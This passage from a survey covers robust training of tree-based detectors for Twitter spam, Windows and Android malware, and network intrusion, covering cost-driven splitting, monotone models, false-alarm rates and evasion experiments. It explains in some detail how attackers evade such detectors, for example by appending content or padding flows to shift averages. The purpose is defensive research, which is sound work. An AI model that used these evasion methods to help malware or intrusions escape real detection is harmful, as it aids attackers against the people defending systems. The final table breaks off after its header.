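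| M1 | 0.08, 0.04, 0.02, 0 | 98.24 | 2.05 | 0.099 | 0.051 | 0.058 | 0.056 |
| M2 | 0.12, 0.06, 0.03, 0 | 96.54 | 4.09 | 0.106 | 0.078 | 0.064 | 0.062 |
| M6 | 0.09, 0.06, 0.03, 0.03 | 97.82 | 2.65 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.070 | 0.068 |
| M10 | 0.04, 0.04, 0.02, 0 | 98.51 | 1.84 | 0.087 | 0.041 | 0.052 | 0.049 |
| M13 | 0.16, 0.16, 0.08, 0 | 94.54 | 5.91 | 0.109 | 0.090 | 0.075 | 0.074 |
| M19 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.10, 0 | 96.48 | 4.75 | 0.054 | 0.041 | 0.051 | 0.051 |

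The 10.6-fold gain in the study's abstract is M2's Cost1 of 0.106 divided by the ordinary model's 0.010. M6's evasion cost is almost as high as M2's, and it raises far fewer false alarms. Compared with C1, M6 has half the FPR and a higher evasion cost under all four sets of weights.

C2 and C3 have higher evasion costs than any of the 19 cost-driven models under all four sets of weights. C3's Cost1 is 15.6 times that of the ordinary model, but its FPR is almost 12%. Cost-driven training gives a better trade-off between robustness and false alarms at the lower FPRs, but it did not produce the most robust detector in the study.

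Wider boxes did not reliably make the models more robust. In the first family, the limit for negligible-cost changes rises from 0.08 in M1 to 0.32 in M5. The FPR rises from 2.05% to 9.62%, but Cost1 peaks at M2 and then falls to 0.034, so M5 is worse than M1 on both measures. A likely reason is that attackers in a very wide box can ruin almost every split, which leaves the algorithm little basis for choosing among them. Chen and colleagues recommend tuning the limits for each application.

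### Weights that did not match the training

A defender's cost estimates will be partly wrong, so it matters how a model performs under weights it was not trained for. M13 belongs to the third family, but its Cost1 of 0.109 is higher than that of any model trained for the Cost1 weights. Chen and colleagues single out M19 in the fourth family. Its Cost4 is 0.051, while M2, M6 and M13, all from other families, reach 0.062 to 0.074. Matching the weights to the training box evidently mattered less than other differences between the models.

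Cost2 is the only set of weights under which the attacker can make high-cost changes, such as renting more servers for landing pages. M1 and M10 were trained on the assumption that the attacker would never make such changes. Between Cost1 and Cost2, their evasion costs fall by about half, from 0.099 to 0.051 for M1 and from 0.087 to 0.041 for M10. M6 was trained to allow for small changes of this kind, and its evasion cost falls only from 0.104 to 0.090. Part of each drop occurs because medium-cost changes are also cheaper under Cost2, but this affects the ordinary model too, and its evasion cost falls by only about a tenth. Training with a small non-zero limit on changes to expensive features therefore seems to give useful protection in case the attacker does change them.

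### What else differed between the models

The ordinary Twitter model has 30 trees with a maximum depth of 8, while all the robust models have 150 trees with a maximum depth of 24. The 10.6-fold gain therefore combines the effects of robust training and a much larger model. An ordinary model of the larger size might be even easier to evade, since Gerlach and colleagues found that smaller changes were enough to fool ordinary forests with deeper trees on their more complex datasets. Nobody has tested this for the Twitter model.

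The cost-driven models are the same size as C1 to C3, but they used different algorithms as well as different limits. The limits cannot fully explain why M6 had half the FPR of C1. Chen and colleagues argue that C1's L-infinity bound makes robustness harder to achieve because it lets the attacker change every feature equally far, but M6's limits are at least as wide as C1's 0.03 for every feature in both directions. M6 therefore had to guard against every change that C1 did, and more. The greedy algorithm or chance may explain its lower FPR.

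Comparing M9 with C3 gives the opposite result. M9's limits of 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10 are at least as wide as C3's, and its FPR is about the same, at 12.16%, but its Cost1 is 0.050, less than a third of C3's. Separating the effect of the limits from that of the algorithm would require a model trained on the Twitter data with the greedy algorithm and an L-infinity bound, which the study does not include.

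Chance may also affect these results because each setting has only one model. In the third family, Cost3 goes from 0.052 to 0.026, 0.049, 0.075, 0.043 and 0.048 as the boxes get wider. With swings this large, M2's lead of 0.002 over M6 under Cost1 is too small to be meaningful. Picking the best of 19 settings also gives an advantage over picking the best of three, and an L-infinity bound smaller than 0.03 might have given a lower FPR than C1's.

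### False alarms per million

Benign items usually far outnumber malicious ones, so even M6's FPR of 2.65% can produce many false alarms. Per million benign items, the ordinary model would raise 8,900 false alarms, M6 26,500 and M2 40,900. If an analyst spent one minute on each alarm, M6 would require about 290 more hours of work per million benign items than the ordinary model.

The share of alerts that are really malicious is

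precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR),

where π is the share of malicious items in the traffic and TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of them that the detector flags. In the Twitter test set, 44% of the tweets are spam, and about 97% of M6's alerts would be correct. The next table assumes one million benign tweets and 10,000 spam tweets instead. The number of spam tweets caught follows from each model's published accuracy and FPR.

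| Model | Spam caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,970 | 8,900 | 53% |
| M6 | 9,840 | 26,500 | 27% |
| M2 | 9,730 | 40,900 | 19% |
| C1 | 9,920 | 54,900 | 15% |
| C3 | 9,680 | 119,600 | 7% |

With M6, almost three out of four alerts would be false. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists neglecting this effect, known as the base-rate fallacy, among the common pitfalls of security research. Stefan Axelsson warned in 2000 that intrusion detectors need a very low FPR for this reason. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) reports that most machine-learning detectors still had an FPR of around 1 in 100, and only rare exceptions reached 1 in 1,000. Robust training that triples the FPR raises a rate that is already too high for many uses.

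### Comparing detectors at a fixed false positive rate

The FPRs of M6 and C1 in the table are not directly comparable, because C1 raises twice as many false alarms but also catches slightly more spam. Both rates depend on the cutoff above which a model flags a tweet, which Chen and colleagues set at 0.5. A higher cutoff would reduce both C1's false alarms and its detections. To compare two detectors fairly, an evaluator picks an FPR that users can tolerate, adjusts each model's cutoff to produce it, and compares how much malicious content each model catches.

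Chen and colleagues report these detection rates in an appendix.

| Model | AUC | Spam caught at 1% FPR | At 5% FPR | At 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9994 | 99.7% | 99.98% | 99.99% |
| M10 | 0.9988 | 97.2% | 99.96% | 99.99% |
| M6 | 0.9968 | 91.6% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| C1 | 0.9943 | 81.8% | 98.4% | 99.99% |
| M2 | 0.9941 | 79.5% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| C3 | 0.9810 | 69.3% | 86.1% | 86.1% |

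At 1% FPR, M6 keeps its lead over C1, but M2, the model with the 10.6-fold gain, falls behind C1. M2 would miss about 11,400 of the 55,732 spam tweets in the test set, M6 about 4,700 and the ordinary model about 145. M2's AUC is only 0.005 below the ordinary model's, although M2 misses almost 80 times as much spam at 1% FPR. The AUCs differ so little because the AUC averages over all cutoffs, including many that no operator would use, as Zaro (2026) explains in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*.

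The published evasion costs do not apply at these cutoffs. A defender has to raise M2's cutoff to lower its FPR from 4.09% to 1%, so a spammer needs a smaller reduction in score to get below it. One spam tweet in five would get through at zero evasion cost. The ordinary model's FPR is already 0.89%, so its cutoff and evasion cost would hardly change. At equal FPR, the gain from robust training is therefore smaller than 10.6-fold, but Chen and colleagues did not measure by how much. Anyone with the models could measure this by putting the new cutoff into the MILP's misclassification constraint.

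The cutoff should come from benign data that the evaluator uses neither for training nor for the final test. Zaro set the cutoff for each of four intrusion detectors at the 99th percentile of its scores on 20,000 benign network flows, which left 200 flows above the cutoff. An FPR of 0.01% would leave only two, too few to set the cutoff reliably. The FPR can also drift. When Zaro set the cutoffs on earlier traffic and tested three of the detectors on later traffic, their FPRs were 1.4% to 1.6% instead of 1%.

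## What works for malware detectors?

Malware authors can add almost anything to a program and it will still run, but removing a part that the program needs breaks it. So the cost of changing a feature depends on whether the attacker is adding or removing content, even more than it does for Twitter spam. A defender can prevent the classifier from lowering its score because of added content, train it against attack costs that differ by feature, or choose features that are hard for attackers to change.

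### Additions of any size

Most robustness guarantees cover small changes, which makes sense for images because an altered picture should still look right to a person. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) points out that victims do not look at a program's bytes, so an attacker can make large changes with little difficulty. Adding sections to a program is easy to automate. Removing an import (a function the program takes from a library) can require the source code, which a criminal who rents malware may not have.

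EXE-Bench, the comparison of 30 Windows malware detectors, shows that guarantees for small changes fit this problem poorly. It includes 24 neural networks that use techniques for proving robustness to limited changes in a file. The best of these scored 0.62 for robustness on a scale from 0 to 1, while the same network without the technique scored 0.79. Some of the attacks inserted megabytes of content. Ponte and colleagues attacked the 24 networks only with files optimised against other models, which should have made the networks look more robust than they are.

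### How monotone trees work

In the extreme case, an attacker can raise every feature as far as he likes but can't lower any. This is a box constraint with l_j = 0 and h_j = ∞ for every feature. The matching defence is a monotone classifier, whose malice score never falls when a feature rises. If the attacker turns x into x′, no feature of x′ is lower than it was in x, so

f(x′) ≥ f(x).

A file that the detector flags therefore stays flagged, whatever the cutoff. Malware that the detector misses already evades it without any changes, so the detection rate under attack equals the ordinary detection rate, and evaluators do not need a MILP for this attacker.

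Cost-aware splitting produces some of this behaviour by itself. Suppose the attacker can change only malicious files, and can raise a feature's value without limit but never lower it. If high values are more common among benign files, the attacker can raise the value in malicious files until both classes have the same share below the threshold. The worst-case Gini gain is then 0, apart from rounding, so training avoids the split. If high values are more common among malicious files, raising more of them only makes the classes easier to separate, so the attacker leaves the files alone and the split keeps its ordinary gain.

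However, a tree can fail to be monotone even if the higher side of every split contains a larger share of malware. Suppose the root of a tree is "sections < 6", and each child splits on the number of imports:

- With fewer than 6 sections, the tree outputs 0.1 below 50 imports and 0.9 otherwise.
- With 6 or more sections, it outputs 0.3 below 200 imports and 0.95 otherwise.

A file with 5 sections and 100 imports gets 0.9. If its author adds one section, the output drops to 0.3.

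XGBoost can prevent this by passing limits down the tree. It rejects a split on a constrained feature if the lower side would get the higher output. Otherwise, the midpoint between the two outputs becomes a maximum for all later leaves on the lower side and a minimum for all later leaves on the higher side. If the two children of the root would output 0.2 and 0.8 as leaves, the midpoint is 0.5. The leaf with 0.9 can then output at most 0.5, and the leaf with 0.3 must output at least 0.5, so adding a section no longer lowers the output. If no tree's output falls when a feature rises, the sum of the trees doesn't fall either.

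### What a monotone detector cannot learn

The limits reduce accuracy because the detector can no longer treat the presence of a feature as evidence that a file is benign. Suppose a benign app contains every feature of a malicious app and some others. A monotone detector has to give the benign app at least as high a score, so it must either miss the malicious app or flag both.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, measured how often Android malware has this problem. It affected 32% of malicious apps when detectors used 10,000 features, 14% when they used 100,000, and 3% when they could use every text string that the feature extractor found. A larger feature set helps because a benign app is less likely to contain all the features of a malicious one.

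Incer, Theodorides and colleagues trained monotone boosted trees on yes-or-no features of Windows programs in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018). According to Herzog and colleagues, the detection rate dropped by about 13%, which Incer's team interpreted as a trade-off for security. Later studies measured both larger and smaller losses, depending on the features.

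### The features have to be monotone too

A monotone classifier protects against real attacks only if the features respond to them in the right direction. Gimenez and colleagues make this precise. Let M be the set of transformations available to an attacker, and write P ≤_M P′ if he can turn program P into program P′ with any number of them. A detector with feature mapping φ, classifier f and cutoff τ is robust if, whenever P ≤_M P′,

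f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ.

The definition sets no limit on the size of the change. The proof that monotonicity is enough has two steps:

1. If the transformations in M never lower a feature, then φ(P) ≤ φ(P′) in every feature.
2. If f is monotone, then f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)), so the score of P′ is at or above the cutoff if the score of P is.

The first step fails for histograms because they record shares. Suppose 200 of a file's 1,000 bytes are zeros. If an attacker adds 1,000 nonzero bytes, the share of zeros falls from 20% to 10%, although he has removed nothing. A count of zeros would be safe because it would stay at 200. EMBER's features include histograms of this kind.

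Average entropy has the same flaw, which is why added text could lower it for the example detector in the first section. Total entropy, the average multiplied by the number of bytes, doesn't fall when an attacker appends content, because the entropy of a mixture is never below the weighted average of its parts. For example, a 1,000-byte file section with 7.6 bits per byte has a total of 7,600 bits. Appending 1,000 bytes of text with 4.5 bits per byte can lower the average, but the total will be at least 7,600 + 4,500 = 12,100 bits.

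Defenders can make some features monotone by reversing them. An attacker can easily remove a signature, which lowers "has a signature" from 1 to 0. The reversed feature, "has no signature", rises from 0 to 1 instead.

### Every robust detector is monotone in some features

Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that any robust detector can be written as a monotone classifier of transformed features g(φ(P)). They rank feature vectors by the detector's score and define g to map them to numbers that rise with the ranking, so the classifier is monotone in the new features by construction.

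The proof needs a small correction. It assumes that an attacker can't lower a robust detector's score, but the definition only requires flagged files to stay flagged. With a cutoff of 0.5, an attacker could lower a file's score from 0.9 to 0.7 and a robust detector would still flag it. The proof works if the ranking uses the verdict, flagged or not flagged, instead of the score.

The simplest g is then the detector's own verdict, so the theorem does not help a defender find a robust detector. It does show that monotonicity by itself does not rule out any robust detector. When a monotone model is less accurate than another robust model, better transformed features could in principle recover the lost accuracy.

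Gimenez and colleagues' ERDALT framework tries to learn such features from examples of attacks. Suppose an attacker can replace one system function with an equivalent one. The count of the first function falls, so it is not monotone, but the combined count of both stays the same. ERDALT learns a linear map L such that L(δ) ≥ 0 for every known change δ in the features. After n transformations,

L(φ(P′)) − L(φ(P)) = L(δ_1) + ... + L(δ_n) ≥ 0.

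A monotone neural network then takes the output of L as input. The guarantee covers only the changes the defender knows about and assumes there are finitely many of them.

### Forty chosen features against EMBER

To test how much the features matter, Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 that are hard to change without the source code, including the number of sections, the total entropy of a section, the number of imported functions and signs of tampering. They trained models on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 benign programs, once with these features and once with EMBER's. The test set had 55,000 malicious programs from 550 families that were not in the training data.

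They then ran eight black-box attacks, for up to a minute each, on 200 malicious programs that the model had detected. Robustness in the table is the share of these programs that the model still detected under all eight attacks.

| Model | 40 features: AUC | 40 features: robustness | EMBER: AUC | EMBER: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
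| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone neural network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |

The choice of features mattered far more than the monotone constraint. On EMBER's features, the constraint lowered the AUC of boosted trees by 4.8 points and did not make them more robust. On the 40 features, the unconstrained forest let through only three of the 200 programs, and its AUC was 1.6 points below the EMBER forest's. Gimenez and colleagues consider this forest the best compromise in the table.

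The monotone boosted trees were robust on the 40 features, as the proof implies, but their AUC was 16.1 points lower than that of ordinary boosted trees. With so few features, losing benign evidence apparently leaves too little information to separate the classes.

A defender can also select features automatically. Gimenez and colleagues kept only the EMBER features whose values had not decreased in any of 1,033 adversarial examples. With these features, no attack succeeded against any of the three tree models. The AUC was 95.2% for the forest, 93.8% for ordinary boosted trees and 86.7% for monotone ones. The forest lost only one point of AUC compared with the full EMBER set. Training on the adversarial examples instead gave an AUC of 97.6% for both the forest and ordinary boosted trees, and about 95% of the attacks failed.

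These results may not hold against new kinds of attack. The selection and the test seem to rely on similar attacks, so a new kind might lower a feature that the selection kept. The AUC is also a poor measure of detection at the low false positive rates that malware detectors need, as Chen and colleagues' Twitter results showed.

### Android detectors under attack

Herzog and colleagues tested monotone models on a larger scale and against stronger attackers. They used 224,965 apps from Google Play and the features of the Android detector DREBIN, text strings that describe, for example, an app's permissions and the Android functions it calls. They trained each detector on apps from 2021 and then updated it every month with labels for 400 apps, mostly chosen because its predictions for them were uncertain. The test covered 30 months, from July 2022 to December 2024.

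The attackers inserted code from benign apps up to 100 times per app. They ranged from one who knew nothing about the detector's features to a white-box attacker. The next table gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, and the share of previously detected malware that each attacker got past the detector. The query column uses the stronger of two attacks that use the detector's scores. In the last column, the white-box attack has modified all the malware, and the detector is trained on the attacked apps.

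| Detector | F1, no attack | Evaded, random insertions | Evaded, queries | Evaded, white-box | F1, attacked and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 38.3 | 78.7% | 91.8% | 100% | 7.5 |
| LightGBM | 38.1 | 67.6% | 100% | 100% | 9.1 |
| Large-spread forest | 24.2 | 87.8% | 97.9% | 100% | 0.2 |
| Monotone LightGBM | 23.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 23.9 |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 38.4 |
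| MalSets without monotonicity | 48.1 | 46.9% | 71.0% | 96.5% | 36.7 |

All the F1 values are low, partly because only about one app in ten was malicious and the apps changed over time. In the test period, 85% of the distinct strings had not appeared in the training year.

Even random insertions got most of the detected malware past ordinary tree ensembles, and monthly retraining on attacked apps barely helped. The monotone LightGBM model was never evaded, but its F1 without an attack was 37% lower than the ordinary model's. That loss is much larger than the 13% from 2018, although the two figures measure different things.

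The large-spread forest, which Calzavara and colleagues designed for fast verification, shows why the type of guarantee matters. Herzog and colleagues set its limit to k = 0.5, so the guarantee does not cover adding a yes-or-no feature, which is a change of size 1. The large-spread condition also prevents trees from sharing a yes-or-no feature, which limited the forest to 11 trees. The restriction lowered accuracy, and the forest was no harder to evade.

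### Does MalSets avoid the usual loss?

MalSets is Herzog and colleagues' own detector. A language model turns each text string from an app into a list of numbers, and a small neural network reduces the list to 200 values. MalSets keeps the highest value at each of the 200 positions across all the app's strings, then adds up these maxima with non-negative weights.

Suppose an app has two strings with the values (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.4). The maximum values in each position are (0.9, 0.4). If an attacker adds a string with the values (0.1, 0.8), the maxima become (0.9, 0.8). Adding a string can raise a maximum but never lower it, so the malice score can't fall.

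According to its abstract, MalSets keeps the robustness of earlier monotone classifiers while achieving state-of-the-art performance. Its F1 of 38.4 matches the ordinary random forest and LightGBM, but two neural detectors in the comparison reached 43.6 and 39.6 without an attack. The same architecture without the monotone constraint reached 48.1, so the constraint lowers F1 by 20%. This loss is smaller than monotone LightGBM's, and MalSets starts from a higher F1.

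Having more features explains only part of MalSets' lead over monotone trees. Increasing the number of features from 10,000 to 100,000 raised the F1 of monotone LightGBM from 23.9 to 28.2. A version of MalSets with the same 100,000 features and no language model reached 40.5, slightly more than MalSets itself. The lead therefore seems to come mainly from learning 200 values and taking their maxima, and less from reading new strings.

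The same idea might work for tree ensembles. The 200 maxima never fall when an attacker adds strings, so they are monotone features in Gimenez and colleagues' sense. A monotone boosted model with these maxima as inputs would also be robust to additions. Herzog and colleagues tried four kinds of monotone classifier on the maxima, but none was a tree ensemble.

Herzog and colleagues test only feature additions. Removing features can never raise a monotone score, so each removal either helps the attacker or does nothing. They acknowledge that removing malicious features without breaking the malware remains an open problem for their approach.

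### Features that attackers have to keep

In *Improving robustness of ML classifiers against realizable evasion attacks using conserved features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2019) looked for conserved features, which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malicious function. For example, a PDF that attacks a computer by running a script has to contain a script.

"Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features" tests whether training PDF malware detectors on simulated attacks, which change feature vectors directly, protects them from real PDFs modified to evade detection. This training worked for detectors that examine a document's content but had little effect for those that examine its structure. Both kinds became significantly more robust when the simulated attacker could not change conserved features, which are those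 an attacker can't alter without breaking the malware. Training against feature changes also protected better against a variety of real attacks than tuning the detector to one of them.

A box constraint can express a conserved feature by setting the limit on decreases to 0. A fully monotone model relies on this limit for every feature it uses. If some of those features are not conserved, an attacker may be able to lower the score by removing them. Tong and colleagues' approach requires the defender to identify the conserved features, but it lets the model treat the others differently.

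### Boosted trees at a 1% false positive rate

In EXE-Bench, Ponte and colleagues set the boosted model's cutoff to an FPR of 1% before attacking it. Its robustness score of 0.80 was the highest of the 30 models, just ahead of a neural network at 0.79. The score averages the detection rate over changes of different sizes, so it can hide differences between small and large attacks. The network did better once the attacks had inserted a few megabytes. Ponte and colleagues suspect that much of the inserted content never reached the network, because it reads only about the first 100 kilobytes of a file. The boosted model's features describe the whole file, so large additions can keep changing its histograms.

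The benchmark included no monotone or cost-aware trees, and all its attacks were black-box. In Herzog and colleagues' Android tests, a white-box attacker evaded ordinary LightGBM every time.

Commercial antivirus products usually combine several detectors. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built such a system with three stages:

1. Signatures identify known malicious and benign files.
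2. An XGBoost model with EMBER features scores the rest.
3. A neural network examines how the remaining files behave in an emulator, which takes about eight seconds per file.

To save time, the second stage can use two cutoffs. Files with a malware probability of at most δ pass as benign, files at or above 1 − δ count as malicious, and only those in between go to the emulator in the third stage. The baseline system has a single cutoff, and every file that the trees do not flag goes to the emulator. Ponte and colleagues tried values of δ from 0.0001 to 0.037 and tuned each complete system to an FPR of about 1%.

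With the largest δ and less training data for the later stages, the system still detected about 96% of malware and was among the fastest. The baseline took at least four seconds per file on average, about ten times as long as most of the other systems, but it was the most robust in almost every attack scenario.

The benign cutoff helps explain the difference. For a malicious file to pass as benign at δ = 0.037, the sum of the trees' outputs must fall to ln(0.037 / 0.963) ≈ −3.3. At δ = 0.0001, it must fall to about −9.2. A larger δ therefore makes it easier to evade the whole system by evading the trees alone. Among the systems with two cutoffs, however, robustness peaked at a δ of about 0.003 to 0.005 rather than at the smallest value, perhaps because a very small δ leaves too many decisions to the weaker third stage.

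The other stages did not reliably make up for the trees' failures. In the baseline, signatures stopped about 75% of the attacked files when the attacker did not know the signatures, but only about 25% when the attacker did. When the third stage was trained on only 3,373 behaviour reports, it stopped almost none of the attacks that got past the first two stages. These figures may all overstate robustness, because Ponte and colleagues optimised the attacks against individual stages or a substitute model rather than the complete system.

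An evaluator of a tree model in such a system should measure the cost of reaching the benign cutoff δ, because a file that only falls below the malware cutoff still goes to the emulator. A monotone model with monotone features would stop attackers from reaching δ by adding to a file, but the study did not test one.

### Choosing between the approaches

Better features are the most promising defence to try first. In tests by Gimenez and colleagues, they made a random forest almost completely robust and lowered its AUC by one or two points. The tests covered only black-box attacks of up to a minute, so a white-box attacker might do much better. The 40 features were also chosen on the assumption that the attacker lacks the source code, but the malware's writer has it.

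Monotone trees are worth the trade-off when attackers mainly add content and the defender needs a guarantee. The guarantee holds at any cutoff, so a team can tighten the FPR from 1% to 0.1% without losing it. The evasion costs of Chen and colleagues' spam models do not hold across cutoffs in this way. But the monotonicity constraint helps little with features such as EMBER's histograms, and it does not protect against attackers removing content.

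Graded costs could account for removals, because a box constraint can allow unlimited increases and small, feature-specific decreases. A defender could also combine the two approaches by training a monotone model and then using the MILP to find the lowest cost of evading it. Raising a feature wouldn't help an attacker evade a monotone model, so the MILP would only need to consider decreases. None of these malware studies tested graded costs in trees. Treant's malware experiment came closest, but its attacker could add only three imported functions.

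Whether a monotone model is the better choice also depends on how many attackers adapt. In the Android test, ordinary LightGBM had an F1 of 38.1 without an attack and 0 under the white-box attack, while the monotone version had 23.9 in both cases. If F1 fell linearly with the share of malware carrying the attack, the two models would have the same F1 at a share of 37%. The real crossover is probably higher, because F1 falls slowly at first. For MalSets and its version without monotonicity, the same calculation gives 21%.

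## What works for intrusion detectors?

Many network intrusion detectors look for attacks in flow records instead of packet contents, partly because so much traffic is encrypted. A flow record summarises one connection between two machines with numbers such as its duration, packet counts and byte counts. An attacker can add packets or delays as easily as a malware author can add content to a file. But these additions can lower the averages and rates that flow records also contain, and the machine at the other end determines part of the record.

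### Which features can an attacker change?

Zaro's tests of intrusion detectors let the attacker change 42 of 82 flow features. He assumed that an attacker controls what their own machine sends and when, but not how the victim replies. The attacker could therefore change the number, size and timing of outgoing packets, but not the server's responses, the protocol or the TCP flags (the control bits that open, acknowledge and close a connection).

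Which features should be treated as fixed depends on the attack. Someone who scans a victim's ports cannot choose the replies, but the operator of a botnet, a group of infected machines that take orders from a command server, controls both ends of the connection and can pad traffic in both directions. Zaro also kept the initial window size fixed. This is the amount of data a machine will accept at the start of a connection, and the sender's operating system sets its own value, so a determined attacker could change it too.

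The table applies the cost categories from the Twitter study to an infected machine that attacks a server its operator does not control. The ratings are illustrative, not measured.

| Feature | Set by | Cost to raise | Cost to lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing packets | Sender | Negligible: send padding | Medium: spread the work over more connections |
| Outgoing bytes | Sender | Negligible: add junk data | Medium: compress or split the data |
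| Duration | Mostly the sender | Low: wait between packets | Medium: the network and server limit the speed |
| Incoming bytes | Server | Medium: request more data | High: the server decides what to return |
| Protocol | Service under attack | High for any change | High for any change |
| Mean packet size | Packets and bytes | No cost of its own | No cost of its own |
| Bytes per second | Bytes and duration | No cost of its own | No cost of its own |

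### A mean that falls when nothing is removed

The last two rows are derived features, which the software calculates from other features. Suppose a flow has 10 packets and 5,000 bytes, for a mean of 500 bytes per packet. The attacker adds 10 packets of 100 bytes each. The flow now has 20 packets and 6,000 bytes, so the mean has fallen to 300 although the attacker removed nothing.

An attacker who can only add traffic can still lower a flow's mean packet size by adding small packets. A box constraint that forbids decreases in the mean is therefore unsound, as is making the malice score monotone in the mean. For example, suppose a detector flags flows with a mean of at least 400 bytes. To evade it with a flow of ten packets totaling 5,000 bytes, the attacker needs to add only four 100-byte packets, which reduce the mean from 500 to 5,400 / 14 ≈ 386 bytes.

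Allowing a fixed decrease does not work well, because the same padding lowers the mean less in a longer flow. Adding ten 100-byte packets to a flow of 1,000 500-byte packets lowers the mean by only about 4 bytes. To lower it by 200 bytes, the attacker would need to add 1,000 packets of 100 bytes. A limit that suits short flows therefore makes the simulated attacker much too powerful on long ones.

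Some derived features are safer because adding packets can move them in only one direction. The total number of bytes and the size of the largest packet never decrease. The size of the smallest packet never increases, so a defender can reverse its sign and treat it as monotone. Means, standard deviations and rates can move either way.

### How to handle derived features

The simplest remedy is to drop the derived features that can either rise or fall. Limits on the remaining counts then apply as stated. A tree can still approximate a mean by splitting on packet and byte counts in turn, but this takes more splits.

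A defender who wants to keep the mean can set limits only on the base counts and calculate the range of the mean from them. Suppose the attacker can add up to 10 packets of 40 to 1,500 bytes. The mean of the ten-packet flow can then be anywhere from 270 to 1,000, and a cost-driven constraint can use that range for this flow and a different range for another. The range covers everything this attacker can do, but it also allows impossible combinations, such as a mean of 270 with no extra packets. Making the score monotone in the counts alone would not protect a model that uses the mean, because the attacker could still reduce the score by lowering the mean.

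The most accurate remedy is to recompute the derived features in the attack model. The simulated attacker changes only the base counts, and the program recalculates everything else before scoring the flow. The MILP can do this exactly for ratios. If N′ and B′ are the new numbers of packets and bytes, the comparison "mean < η" is the same as

B′ − η · N′ < 0,

which is linear in N′ and B′. If each added packet has at least 40 bytes, the program also needs the constraint B′ ≥ B + 40 · (N′ − N), where N and B are the original counts. A standard deviation has no such linear form.

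### What would a real attacker know?

Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, describe an attacker who already controls a machine inside the network and wants to stay unnoticed. They ask how much power he has over five things:

- **Training data:** He is unlikely to reach it, because the organisation or its supplier keeps it on protected machines.
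- **Trained model:** He is unlikely to see this either. An attacker who had taken over the detector would have more direct ways to do damage.
- **Features:** He can guess some of them, since most detectors read similar traffic data.
- **Feedback:** He usually gets none, because alerts go to the security staff.
- **Depth of manipulation:** He can change real traffic but cannot edit the feature vector directly.

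An attacker can get feedback if the network automatically blocks the traffic it detects, or if they buy the same commercial detector and test it themselves. Otherwise, each query adds suspicious traffic and raises the risk of discovery. None of the cost models in the earlier sections includes this risk.

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed attacks published up to March 2021 and concluded that few assumed realistic conditions. By their standard, it is unrealistic to assume that an attacker can send hundreds of queries per flow or run an exact search with full knowledge of the trees. Tests that make either assumption therefore overestimate how often ordinary attackers would succeed.

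### Hardening random forests against botnets

The same team had earlier tried to harden a tree-based detector in *Hardening Random Forest Cyber Detectors Against Adversarial Attacks* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2019). They used CTU-13, a public collection of more than 20 million flows from a university network with infected machines. They trained a separate forest for each of six botnet families, using 20 features and a ratio of 20 benign flows to every malicious one.

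The simulated attacker increased one or more of four features: duration, outgoing bytes, incoming bytes and packets. The smallest increase was 1 unit, and the largest were 120 seconds, 1,024 bytes and 100 packets. Fifteen combinations of features, nine sizes of increase and six families gave 810 altered test sets. The program recalculated features such as bytes per second after each change, but it did not enforce every dependency. Some test sets gained packets without gaining bytes, which is impossible in real traffic if the byte count includes packet headers.

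The defence is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs:

1. Train a forest on the ordinary labels, benign or malicious.
2. Relabel each training flow with the share of trees that call it malicious. If 69 of 100 trees do, the new label is 0.69.
3. Train a second forest to predict these shares, and round its output to get a verdict.

Graded labels are meant to keep the second forest from drawing overly rigid boundaries. For comparison, Apruzzese and colleagues also retrained an ordinary forest with a tenth of the altered flows added to its training data. The table gives recall, the share of malicious flows detected, averaged over the families and attacks.

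| Forest | Recall without attack | Recall under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.968 | 0.257 |
| Retrained on altered flows | 0.970 | 0.499 |
| Distilled | 0.975 | 0.515 |

Distillation doubled recall under attack without reducing ordinary recall, but almost half of the altered flows still evaded detection. The distilled forest is probably more vulnerable than this result suggests, because the table averages over attacks that were fixed in advance. An attacker who knew the forest could pick the change that works best for each flow. It is also unclear whether the graded labels caused the improvement, because the distilled forest predicts numbers instead of classes, and the study did not test such a forest with ordinary labels.

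Apruzzese and colleagues also tried leaving out the four features that the attacker changes. Average precision fell from 0.977 to 0.850 and recall from 0.968 to 0.897. False alarms rose from about 2 to about 18 for every 100 correct alerts. The detector also appears to have kept total bytes, bytes per second and other features that depend on the omitted ones, so an attacker could still influence it. A defender who removes features for security also has to remove any features derived from them.

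### Does training on impossible traffic help?

Realistic attacks are slow to generate, so training on unrealistic ones would save time if it worked equally well. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. For botnets, the realistic attack was FENCE, which changes one traffic feature and then adjusts the features that depend on it. For malware, it was AIMED, which modifies real Windows programs and checks that they still run. For text, it was TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms.

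The unrealistic attacks were PGD, which ignores all dependencies between features, and, for text, an attack that misspells words. The table gives accuracy under the realistic attack for one botnet family, Windows malware and film reviews.

| Task | Model | No hardening | Unrealistic training | Realistic training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
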